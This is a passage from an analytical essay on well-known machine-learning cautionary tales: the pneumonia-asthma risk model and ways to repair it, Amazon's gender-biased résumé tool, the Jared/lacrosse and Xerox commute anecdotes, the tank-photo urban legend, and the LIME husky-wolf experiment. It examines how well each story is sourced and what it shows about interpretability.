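Intensive care also seems a weak explanation. Zein and Erzurum found that patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of going to intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers only people who were already in intensive care with severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. If getting into intensive care were the whole explanation, this gap should have largely disappeared,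 because all of these patients were in intensive care. However, these are raw percentages from a small group, and doctors may send asthma patients to intensive care when they are less ill than other patients.

The most useful test of the competing explanations is a study of influenza patients. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) covers 1,520 patients admitted to 75 British hospitals during the 2009–10 pandemic, about a sixth of whom had pneumonia. Among those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed high-dependency or intensive care, against 19.8% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.51. At most about one in nine of the asthma patients could have gone to intensive care, so intensive care cannot explain why most of them survived.

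The researchers then added possible explanations to a statistical model one at a time to see which moved the odds ratio towards 1. Age and other illnesses hardly changed it. Adding admission within four days of the first symptoms raised it to 0.64, and adding use of inhaled steroids before admission instead raised it to 0.63. With both in the model, it was 0.73 and no longer statistically significant. Myles and colleagues conclude that early admission and inhaled steroids explain most of the difference. That seems to overstate the result, since 0.73 is only about halfway from 0.51 to 1 and the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 1.17.

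The evidence on steroids is mixed. In the British data, inhaled steroids were associated with better outcomes for patients with asthma but not for the 51 users without it. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* takes this as a sign that the drugs do not themselves protect against influenza. Terraneo and colleagues saw no difference between asthma patients who used inhaled steroids and those who did not. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* found no link between the drugs and death among 473 pneumonia patients with chronic lung conditions, but only ten of those patients died, so the study could easily have missed a link.

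To check whether early attention to symptoms explained the asthma pattern, Dusemund and colleagues looked at patients with heart failure, who also see doctors often. These patients died more often than their matched controls (12.5% against 9.4%), which the researchers took as evidence against that explanation. The check is weak because heart failure is itself dangerous and, as they acknowledge, doctors may mistake pneumonia for heart trouble and treat it late.

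Asthma patients may also have died less often because their illness was less dangerous when they arrived. Hospital records include only admitted patients, and if doctors admit people with asthma for milder pneumonia, fewer of them will die regardless of how well treatment works. Terraneo's asthma patients did have less severe pneumonia on arrival. The British asthma patients did not look less ill, since 68% were in severe respiratory distress, compared with 35% of the others. But Myles and colleagues suggest that some had come in with asthma attacks set off by the virus, and doctors can treat these attacks more easily than the infection.

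A biological cause is possible too. Zein and Erzurum found the same advantage in urinary and skin infections, where noticing breathing trouble early would not help much, and they propose that the immune system in asthma is already primed to fight infection. Any such effect is not constant, though. A study reported in Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) found 35% lower odds of death with asthma, while *Comorbid Asthma Increased the Risk for COVID-19 Mortality in Asia* pooled 103 studies and found 42% higher odds.

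The gap in other hospitals is much smaller for chronic lung disease, the second condition with an odd sign in the 2015 paper. Swiss patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease died slightly less often than their controls, 5.8% against 6.7%. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* found 16.5% against 18.6% in Missouri, with overlapping confidence intervals.

None of these studies used the 1987–88 records, and asthma care has changed since then. Still, they suggest that intensive care is only one possible explanation for the asthma patients' lower risk, and probably not the best one. The explanation affects whether the rule was an error. If prompt hospital treatment kept the asthma patients alive, sending them home would be as dangerous as commonly claimed. If they were less ill to begin with, or if their immune systems protected them, they would still be at lower risk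 at home, and the rule would be roughly right even for deciding whom to admit.

Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma "have much higher risk (if not hospitalized)". The claim is medically plausible, and *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* found that people with asthma are hospitalized with pneumonia more often. But that finding is about admission to hospital, and none of the pneumonia studies compares patients with and without asthma who stayed at home. A hospital would still be right to distrust the rule, because wrongly sending an asthma patient home could be fatal, while an unnecessary admission mostly costs money.

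### Deleting, redrawing and retraining

In the 2015 model, every term averages zero over the training patients. Deleting the asthma term therefore has the same effect as setting it to zero. The model then treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise similar patient of average risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes researchers working with a physician to make this repair to the same pneumonia model, using an editing program called GAM Changer. An earlier paper on the program, *GAM Changer* (2021), shows how a user could instead redraw the age curve, replacing the sudden rise in risk in the late eighties with a straight line from age 81 to 87.

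Deleting the asthma term removes the lower risk the model learned from the records, but it doesn't add the higher risk asthma patients would face at home. In the invented example, the deletion gives all 9,000 patients a predicted risk of 8.9%. This puts the asthma patients above the 8% threshold, so they stay in hospital. But their risk at home is 20%, and a hospital with a 10% threshold would still send them all home.

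The editor can also make the term positive, but must then choose how large to make it, and a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may not know the right size. With the other patients' risk at 9.25%, a coefficient of +0.2 gives an asthma patient a predicted risk of about 11%, while +0.8 gives about 18%.

Testing on the old records cannot show whether to keep, remove or reverse the asthma coefficient, because a model that keeps the original pattern scores higher on them. If the example's model ranked patients by asthma alone, its AUC would be 0.517 with the negative coefficient, 0.5 with none and 0.483 with a positive one, so repairs that are better for admissions score worse on this test.

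Retraining without the asthma input, rather than editing the model, can bring the pattern back through inputs that go with asthma, such as wheezing, which the pneumonia records include. Suppose that in the example 80% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others wheeze, and that wheezing itself doesn't affect the risk of death. Then 1,600 patients wheeze, half of them with asthma, and 126 of the 1,600 die (7.9%), compared with 679 of the other 7,400 (9.2%). A model trained with wheezing but not asthma among its inputs predicts lower risk for patients who wheeze. At the 8% threshold it sends home all 1,600 of them, including the 800 with asthma, and it has no asthma term for a reader to correct.

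For this reason, Caruana's 2022 slides advise keeping the suspect inputs during training, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and then deleting or editing the terms. If the asthma input is present, its term can absorb the asthma pattern, so little of it ends up in the wheezing term. In practice the separation is rarely complete. The slides list an obstructed airway as another input that lowers risk, and deleting only the asthma term leaves that one in place. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a display of correlated features beside the curve being repaired, which helps an editor notice such overlaps, but the editor still has to decide what to do about them.

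Two other repairs change the training data. Leaving out the asthma patients keeps the model from linking wheezing to their low death rate, but the model then has to extrapolate to a group missing from its training data. In the example, it would assign them the other patients' death rate of 9.25%. Recording every asthma patient as a death, to reflect the care they needed, makes the model rate them as high-risk. Caruana and colleagues mention this option but regret that it treats a need for care as a death, and the predictions for these patients would no longer be probabilities of any real outcome.

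### Predicting what a decision would do

All of these repairs start from a model of what happened under past care and try to push it towards what would happen under a new policy. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when using such a model does harm. They consider a treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the model arrives, everyone is treated alike; afterwards, treatment depends on whether the predicted probability is above a threshold. If the outcome is death, withdrawing treatment from a group harms it exactly when

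P(death if treated | group) < P(death if untreated | group)

For the invented asthma patients, with hospital care as the treatment, the comparison is 6.5% against 20%. The condition does not include the model's accuracy on past data, so harm is possible at any AUC.

Accuracy after deployment can mislead as well. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, and reserves it for those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, which widens the gap between the groups, so the model's AUC stays the same or improves and anyone monitoring it would count the deployment as a success.

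In the asthma case, by contrast, the AUC would fall. Once the invented hospital sends its asthma patients home, the group that the model ranks as safest has the highest death rate, and the AUC for asthma alone drops from 0.52 to 0.44. Monitoring would detect the fall, but only after people had died. A fall in AUC also doesn't prove harm. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating high-risk patients successfully, fewer of them die and the AUC falls too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, the model has been useless for decisions, because patients' outcomes have not changed.

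Developers could instead predict the outcome of each option from the start. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) writes Y(1) for the outcome with an intervention and Y(0) for the outcome without it. If the intervention is hospital admission, patients with characteristics X have a risk of E[Y(1) | X] if admitted and E[Y(0) | X] if not, and the difference is the effect of admission. In the invented example, admission lowers the risk of death by 13.5 percentage points for asthma patients and by less than one point for the others. Ranking patients by benefit therefore puts those with asthma first for a bed, although ranking by recorded risk puts them last.

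Estimating these quantities from records requires that the records include the factors behind the treatment decisions. According to the same paper, the method may fail if a decision-maker relied on an unrecorded assessment, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is sicker than the test results indicate.

Researchers also have to define what "untreated" means. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which deals with statins, compares models that predict risk if a person stays untreated with models that predict risk under a strategy of "do nothing", and tests each kind with different calculations. The tests estimate when people who took statins would have fallen ill without them, which requires an estimate of how much the drug helps. For pneumonia, the equivalent would be an estimate of how much hospital care helps patients with asthma. The hospital would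 also have to say whether "home" means home with antibiotics and a nurse's visit or home with nothing.

The old hospital records cannot supply that estimate because they cover only inpatients. No method, interpretable or not, could learn from them what happens to an asthma patient at home. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to find out would usually be unethical. Anyone who edits the coefficient by hand therefore has to get the new value from another source, such as studies that include patients treated at home, or a doctor's judgement.

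## Amazon's recruiting tool: one news report from unnamed sources

Unlike the pneumonia story, which is described in published papers, the Amazon story rests almost entirely on one article, which the news agency Reuters published on October 10, 2018. The reporter, Dastin, talked to five people familiar with the project, but the article does not quote a memo, a test result or any part of a model.

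### What the five people described

Amazon's team began work in 2014 at the company's engineering office in Edinburgh and grew to about a dozen people. Amazon was about to hire heavily, and its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the autumn of 2018. One of the five told Dastin that people at the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars, as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

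The team built its 500 models for particular job functions and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received the training résumés over ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the models' ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They favoured résumés with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "these particular terms", and by the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team.

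The penalties have more support than the verbs, because Dastin attributes the penalties to "people familiar with the matter", so at least two, and the verbs to only one person. The tool's existence is not in doubt, because Amazon acknowledged it in a statement to Reuters denying that recruiters had used it to evaluate candidates.

### Why the project ended

Dastin twice gives a reason for the project's end, and neither sentence mentions gender. He first writes that Amazon disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project. Much further down, after he writes that gender bias "was not the only issue", his sources say that problems with the underlying data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that Amazon shut the project down when the technology was returning results "almost at random".

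The order of the article makes the bias look more decisive than this. It describes the penalties near the top, followed by the edits, the sources' warning that the models might find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, and the executives' loss of hope. Anyone who stops there will assume the executives gave up because of the bias. Arab News reprinted Dastin's article the same day, keeping the headline about bias but putting the near-random results in the summary above the text.

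The tool could easily have been both biased and close to random. Suppose its scores were random, except that women's were 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. A cut-off that let through 5% of the men would let through only about 2.6% of the women, even though the scores would not predict who could do the job. Fixing the bias in such a tool would still leave it useless, which is a good reason to doubt that the bias alone ended the project.

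The sequence of events also supports this. Amazon first responded to the penalties by editing the models and continuing the project. The dates are imprecise, but they suggest that the team worked for perhaps another year or more after finding the problem. If the edited models had picked good engineers, Amazon might well have kept them.

However, the sources also said that editing could not guarantee fair results, and an employer has legal as well as moral reasons to worry about that. The bias may have been a large part of why the executives lost hope. Dastin does not say whether any of the five sources took part in the decision, so they may not have known how much the bias mattered. The article supports, at most, the conclusion that Amazon edited the models because of the bias and later halted the project for several reasons, probably including the bias.

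### What the article leaves out

Dastin does not say what type of model Amazon used, how large the penalties were, how many of the 500 models had them, or how anyone noticed. A penalty of a hundredth of a star would fit the article as well as a penalty of two stars.

Dastin also doesn't say what the models were trained to predict, which affects the usual explanation of the bias. He writes that it arose because most of the résumés came from men. That would not be enough if the models learned to separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones. Suppose 8,000 men and 2,000 women had applied, and "women's" appeared on 400 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. In a logistic regression with this word as its only input, the coefficient would be zero if Amazon had hired 10% of each sex, because the word would make no difference to an applicant's chances. If Amazon had hired 10% of the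 men but only 5% of the women, the coefficient would be about −0.65.

If the models instead scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants, a male majority among those applicants could be enough to produce the bias. Any word that was rare among them would count against a candidate, even if the few people who used it had done well. The first kind of model would have copied a bias in Amazon's earlier hiring decisions, while the second could have produced one that the recruiters never had. Readers can't tell from the article which happened.

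### Reading the weights or comparing the scores

People often cite the case as an example of what reading a model can reveal, so it matters how Amazon found the penalized words. If each model added up a weight for every term, as logistic regression does, an engineer could have looked up "women's" and seen a negative weight. But 500 models with 50,000 terms each would have had 25 million weights, too many to read, so the engineer would have had to sort each list and look at the extremes, or search for words that seemed likely to cause trouble. The colleges would have been harder to spot, since their names look suspicious only to someone who knows they are women's colleges.

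The other route works without seeing inside the model. An engineer compares the average scores of men and women who applied for the same job and, if women score lower, changes the résumés to find the cause. For example, the engineer can replace "women's chess club captain" with "chess club captain" in a copy of a résumé and score it again. A script could repeat this for every term. In a model that only adds up weights, deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's coefficient, so both routes give the same answer. In a neural network, the change would depend on the rest of the résumé, but the test would still work.

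Researchers and regulators still rely on comparing outputs. Fortune (2026) describes a Stanford study that found racial disparities in the recommendations of a hiring algorithm from Pymetrics. New York City's bias audits also compare results by race and gender. Employers have had to publish these audits since July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

The wording of the Reuters article gives a few hints about how Amazon found the bias. The statement that the system was "not rating candidates" in a gender-neutral way suggests that Amazon compared scores. The detail about single words suggests that someone read the model's weights, although the deletion test would also have revealed it. Whoever noticed the verbs must have counted words in men's and women's résumés, because a positive weight on "executed" does not show that men use the word more often.

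Dastin also reports that the algorithms learned to give little significance to skills that were common across IT applicants. This could mean that someone had looked at the weights, or it could equally describe a standard text-processing technique that discounts words found in most documents.

People on the team could probably see some kind of weight or effect for each term, since the sources talk about terms so freely. It is less likely that they first noticed the problem by reading these. The article's only direct comment on interpretability is about the field in general, not Amazon's models. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that making sure an algorithm is really interpretable was "still quite far off".

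### Why removing the word was not enough

The sources had good reason to warn that edited models might find other ways to discriminate. A model that has learned to prefer men can still favor them without the word "women's", because many other words are more common on one sex's résumés than on the other's. These words are proxies for sex, just as wheezing was a proxy for asthma in the earlier example.

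Take the 8,000 men and 2,000 women again, with 10% of the men and 5% of the women hired. Amazon now deletes "women's" and retrains. Suppose the remaining terms include 20 verbs like "executed", each of which appears on 40% of men's résumés and 20% of women's, independently of the others, and none of which has anything to do with skill. Each verb that is present doubles the odds that the applicant is a man. Each one that is absent multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For a résumé with k of the 20 verbs,

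odds of a man = 4 × 2ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ

where the 4 reflects the four men who applied for every woman. A typical man uses eight of the verbs, which gives odds of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance that he is a man. A typical woman uses four, and the chance falls to 39%. The best prediction of being hired is 5% plus another 5% multiplied by the chance of being a man, so it is 9.9% for the typical man and 7.0% for the typical woman. Twenty harmless-looking verbs have brought back more than half of the original gap of five percentage points.

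The deletion helps the 400 women who had "women's" on their résumés, because the original model could identify them as women with certainty and would have given them 5%. The deletion does almost nothing for the other 1,600, who never used the word.

A person reading the retrained model would have trouble finding this. Each verb has a positive weight too small to attract attention, and the weights might look like a reasonable reward for energetic prose. Comparing the average scores of men and women would reveal the gap immediately, if Amazon knew applicants' sex or could guess it from their first names. The team could not learn from that comparison which words caused the gap, or whether a real difference in qualifications explained part of it.

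Amazon could have gone further and removed every term that was much more common among one sex. That might have removed many of the 50,000 terms, including some that described real skills. Dastin does not say whether the team tried this, or whether it made its edits by setting the offending terms' weights to zero or by removing the terms and retraining the model.

### Whether recruiters used it

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

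Both accounts can be true if "evaluate" refers to the formal assessment of someone who has applied. The sources say the team wanted software that could search the web for people worth recruiting, and a recruiter who used such a list to decide whom to contact might not call that evaluating anyone. The people the recruiter never contacted would still have lost a chance at a job. Upturn (2018) describes hiring as a series of smaller decisions, in which software can rule candidates out early or move some up for further review. The Stanford researchers make a similar point about Pymetrics, whose recommendation puts an applicant into the pool that a human reviews but does not guarantee an interview.

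Amazon's tool came closer to real use than the pneumonia network, which no document shows a doctor using. But nobody has said how many recruiters saw the tool's recommendations, for how long, or whether this was before or after the edits. The article does not identify any applicant who missed out on a job because of the tool, and it would be hard for any applicant to know.

### How the retellings changed the story

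Retellings began within days, and most simplified the story. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) gives bias as the only reason Amazon dropped the project. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that Amazon "canned" the tool only a year after work began in 2014, once the discrimination was clear. That moves the end of the project back to the year Amazon noticed the problem and leaves out the edits and everything that followed. Dastin had interviewed Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, for his story, and her version appeared two days after his.

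Other accounts made the harm sound more severe. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* describes the tool as "rejecting women candidates", and Constangy's *Recruiting AI discriminates against women?!*, a law firm's blog post that relies on the Daily Mail, says it excluded applicants from all-female schools. Dastin reported lower ratings rather than rejections, and his claim about schools covered graduates of two colleges. Accounts that say Amazon "stopped using" the tool also overstate the evidence, because they imply that it was in regular use, which Amazon denied and the sources only partly supported.

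Amazon had disbanded the team well over a year before the public first heard of it, so public embarrassment cannot have caused the decision. Yet years later, Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon's Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist* stated that Amazon had reportedly disbanded the team following the scandal.

All of these versions rely on Dastin's five sources, directly or through another newspaper, so repeating the story doesn't make it better supported. A model file or an internal memo from 2015 or 2016 would support it far more, as would a named member of the Edinburgh team who could explain how the penalty was discovered.

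### What Amazon built next

One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon had kept a "much-watered down version" of the engine for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In November 2022 the news site Recode reported on a confidential Amazon document about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Amazon had been experimenting with the tool for a year, according to Recruiting News Network's *Are laid off Amazon recruiters being replaced by robots?* (2022). Analytics India Magazine's summary of the document says that the tool learned from current employees' performance reviews, their résumés and the assessments they had taken when they applied. It then predicted which new applicants would do well in software development and other jobs. Amazon's internal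 paper concluded that the tool's precision was comparable to that of recruiters working by hand.

Performance reviews are arguably a better target than past résumés because they concern how people did their jobs. But managers' reviews may also be biased, and Amazon has them only for people it hired. They therefore cannot show how rejected applicants would have done, just as the pneumonia records could not show what happened to patients at home. A tool could also match the recruiters' precision by repeating their preferences, so matching it doesn't establish that the tool treats women fairly.

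Writers quickly connected the new tool to the old one. ERE (2022), a site for recruiters, described the new tool as technology "that began years ago", and Analytics India Magazine presented it as a revival of the old bot. Amazon may have used some of the same people or code, but the published details of the document do not show this, and the two tools were trained on different data.

Amazon's web pages show that software now does some of the work the old tool was meant to do. On an undated page about its hiring tools, Amazon says that for some types of job, machine learning picks out candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else, so the software can speed up an application but cannot reject it, although the people left waiting may find fewer places open. On a more recent page about "2026 and beyond", Amazon describes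 technology that rates how well candidates fit a role at the first screening. It reports that candidates who reach an interview with the technology's help are 24% more likely to get a positive result than those evaluated without it, but it does not give the underlying rates or break them down by sex.

The earlier page also describes how Amazon audits outcomes for bias. Before launching a tool, Amazon studies whether it benefits different groups similarly, and afterwards it monitors whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race. The page does not mention anyone reading a model's weights, which is notable because Amazon's earlier recruiting tool is a standard example used to argue for doing so. Amazon says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the newer tool, but the page gives no figures that an outsider could check.

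In April 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering other companies hiring software whose AI agents interview candidates by voice, give them tests and score them, according to its announcement, *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). AWS vice president Pasquale DeMaio told the trade site TechTarget that the company had based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems (*Amazon Connect Talent*). AWS intends it for employers that need large numbers of workers quickly. Amazon was in that position in 2025, when it took on about 250,000 seasonal staff, according to the Reuters report reprinted in Allwork.Space's *Amazon Launches AI-Led 'Connect Talent' To Automate Interviews, Speed Mass Hiring* (2026).

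GeekWire reports that recruiters who use the product see scores and transcripts without names or résumés. This hides "women's chess club captain" and college names, but candidates still have to describe their experience in their own words, and word choice was among the proxies in the old tool. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* promises recruiters clear reasoning with each score, which explains the result but doesn't show the model's weights. It also says that scoring every candidate by the same criteria helps to reduce human preconceptions, though the 2015 models also applied the same criteria to everyone, including the penalty for "women's".

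## Short hiring anecdotes and stories with no traceable source

Dastin's report on Amazon gives a company, a city and some dates, but articles about biased hiring software often add shorter stories with much less to check. In one, a program that screened résumés favoured people called Jared who had played lacrosse. In another, Xerox decided not to count a long commute against applicants, although it knew long commuters were more likely to quit.

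### Jared and lacrosse

The Jared story seems to have first been published in October 2018, the same month as Dastin's article, when the news site Quartz quoted Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer. Before deciding whether to use a résumé-screening tool, one of Girouard's clients wanted to know what it screened for. An audit found that the tool's two best predictors of job performance were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse, and the client did not use it.

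Girouard is a named source, and as the client's lawyer he probably heard both the result and the client's reasons directly. But he named neither the client nor the vendor, and neither has publicly confirmed the story. His silence is not suspicious, since lawyers have to keep their clients' business confidential, but it prevents anyone else from asking what kind of model it was or how many résumés it was trained on. Girouard also had a professional interest in the subject. His firm's notice, Nilan Johnson Lewis' *Mark Girouard Authors Article on Big Data in Recruiting and Hiring*, announces his article on the perils of hiring algorithms.

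A model could easily produce this finding by accident. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and rates a fifth of them as top performers, and that there are 100 first names which exactly three employees share. If names have nothing to do with performance, the chance that all three people with a given name are top performers is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 names is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A careful modeller would discount a word that appears on only three résumés, but without that check, a model would quite often link a name such as Jared to high performance.

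OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* interprets the result as a tool selecting affluent white applicants because it had learned from biased past decisions. That is a reasonable guess about lacrosse, which has a reputation for wealthy players, but the name could equally be noise from too little data. An employer should refuse the tool in either case, but it would be an example of copied prejudice only if the first explanation is right.

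In one respect, Girouard's account fits the popular lesson better than the Amazon story does. The client insisted on knowing what the model used and turned the tool down after someone found two particular inputs. Comparing the average scores of men and women would not have revealed "lacrosse" as an input, so the audit must have involved reading the weights, a post-hoc explanation or tests on altered résumés. However, the client only declined to buy the tool, and the vendor may have sold it to another customer, either unchanged or with first names removed.

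Later versions leave out the lawyer and his client. OnLabor mentions "one notorious" tool, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) describes an imaginary future workplace staffed only by lacrosse-playing Jareds. In Recruiting Trends' *In the Fight Against Bias, AI Faces Backlash*, Caitlin MacGregor, head of the hiring-software company Plum, describes a well-regarded product that looked for high performers through their social media profiles. She says researchers opened its "black box" and found that it favoured people who played lacrosse and tennis and read Harry Potter. This may be a different product, or the same anecdote after a few retellings. MacGregor names neither the product nor the researchers, and her company sells software designed to counteract bias.

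### Xerox and the long commute

The commuting story has better sources, but they differ from the version most people know. Joseph Walker (September 2012) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Meet the New Boss* that Xerox had handed all hiring for its 48,700 call-centre jobs to software, with advice from a start-up called Evolv. Applicants took a 30-minute test and received a red, yellow or green score, and Xerox mostly hired those who scored green. It wanted people who would stay at least six months, long enough to recover the $5,000 cost of training.

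Evolv had found that employees who lived farther from a call centre were more likely to quit. According to Walker, Evolv did not use this in its American scoring because distance could be linked to race and the company feared breaking equal-opportunity law. Walker does not credit Xerox with any part in the decision. He doesn't quote anyone on the point, but the information presumably came from Evolv, which knew what was in its own score and had an interest in appearing careful.

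Reports from the following year make it less certain that Evolv kept to this. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013), which quotes Xerox's head of recruiting, Teri Morse, on the screening, describes a short commute as "a must" and mentions no decision to ignore it. A blog post on employment testing, *From What Distance is Discrimination* (2013), quotes a report in which Evolv told clients that employees living within five miles of work stayed longest, 20% longer than the group that left soonest. The blogger compared this with Evolv's caution in 2012 and thought the company had changed its view. Evolv may instead have kept distance out of its American score while still publishing the finding and using it to describe the ideal worker. Walker's own article reports both the exclusion and Evolv's profile of a good employee, which includes living near the job.

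The popular version comes from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. It says Xerox's managers noticed that many of the people with long commutes came from poor neighbourhoods, so Xerox, "to its credit", removed the commuting data from the model and gave up a little efficiency for fairness. This version changes the actor from the vendor to the client, the concern from race to poverty, and the motive from worry about lawsuits to conscience. O'Neil's only endnote on Evolv cites the MIT Technology Review article, which supports none of this. Someone at Xerox may have told her the story, but she names nobody. She repeated it at a launch event for the book, and the Ford Foundation's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which shares the book's title, summarises her account as Xerox having "adjusted the formula".

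O'Neil also leaves out Walker's reporting on Kenexa, a much larger testing company that had found the same link between commuting and quitting and used it. Kenexa asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs how long their commute would be, and gave lower scores for longer commutes. Jeff Weekley, who oversaw the assessments, explained this on the record. Kenexa had tested 30 million people the year before. People retell the story of the other vendor, which made the more virtuous choice not to use the link.

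The commuting pattern was also not an error like the one people see in the asthma rule, since long commutes are tiring and expensive and probably do cause people to quit. A person who read the model would see that distance lowered the score, as anyone would expect. To see the objection, they would have to know who lives where in an American city, which the model's weights do not contain.

Leaving out distance would not have made the hiring fair by itself. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Contractor Agrees to Pay $175,000 To Settle Alleged Hiring Discrimination* describes an allegation that a former Xerox business in Portland discriminated in 2012 against 1,121 women, African Americans and Asians who applied for customer care jobs. *US Department of Labor reaches agreement with Conduent Inc* (2021) describes a similar allegation about 1,624 applicants in Oklahoma between 2013 and 2015,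 which the company settled for $395,000. The announcements do not describe how either office chose its staff, so the cases are not evidence against Evolv's software. But they cover years when, by Walker's and Morse's accounts, Xerox was using that software to screen call-centre applicants, so a story about a company choosing fairness over efficiency should at least mention them.

### The tanks and the weather

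Unlike the two hiring stories, a much older story about a neural network and tanks can't be traced to a named person or a dated article. In the usual telling, the American army trained a network to find tanks in photographs of woodland. It did perfectly, even on photographs that the researchers had held back, but failed completely on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the original tank pictures had been taken in one kind of weather and all the empty ones in another, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine instead of tanks.

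In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s. He and several others searched for the original for more than five years. When a version cited a source at all, the source was only another recent retelling.

People who have told the story include a lecturer at Rice University, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the textbook writers Gordon Rugg and Blay Whitby, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Their versions make the same point, but almost all the other details differ.

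| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it had learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | woods with and without tanks | sunny or cloudy days | new photographs of the same woods |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | friendly and enemy tanks in the Gulf War | clear or fuzzy pictures | a trial in which tanks fired at everything or nothing |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or winter gloom | a failed demonstration to the military |
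| Minsky, 2011 | forest with and without camouflaged tanks | how a laboratory had developed the film | the researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | a firing range with and without tanks | morning or afternoon shadows | it detected a tank completely hidden by a dune |

The weather also varies, with some tellers putting the tanks in the sun and others putting them under cloud. One man told Gwern that he had heard the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. Many tellers admit that the story may be untrue. The Dreyfus brothers called it a "legend" in their article, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he put the story in a book the same year.

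The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy one, so the network might only be telling bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked.

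A real project of that period fits the story fairly well. In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, at the company Philco-Ford, built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the group described a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images, which would have prevented the mistake in the story. Gwern suggests that Fredkin put his question to these researchers, that listeners repeated it as a finding, and that no one corrected them because the work was secret.

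This is a good guess, but there is no evidence that Fredkin attended a talk by Kanal or Randall. Gwern's research shows that none of the people who tell the story as fact has given a reason to believe it, but it cannot rule out that such a blunder happened, particularly in work that an army kept secret.

The story is a poor argument for readable models because in most versions nobody reads the network. The network fails a test on new photographs, and somebody then works out why by looking at the old ones.

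### The husky that looked like a wolf

The classifier that confused huskies with wolves did exist. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, whom Nave quoted on the asthma story, built it with two colleagues to test LIME, their method of post-hoc explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", choosing 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

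They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction. This time, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

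The explanations probably helped, but the same students answered the same questions twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without them. The researchers had also planted a very obvious fault. The result shows that people can recognise such a fault when an explanation highlights it, but not how often real models have one.

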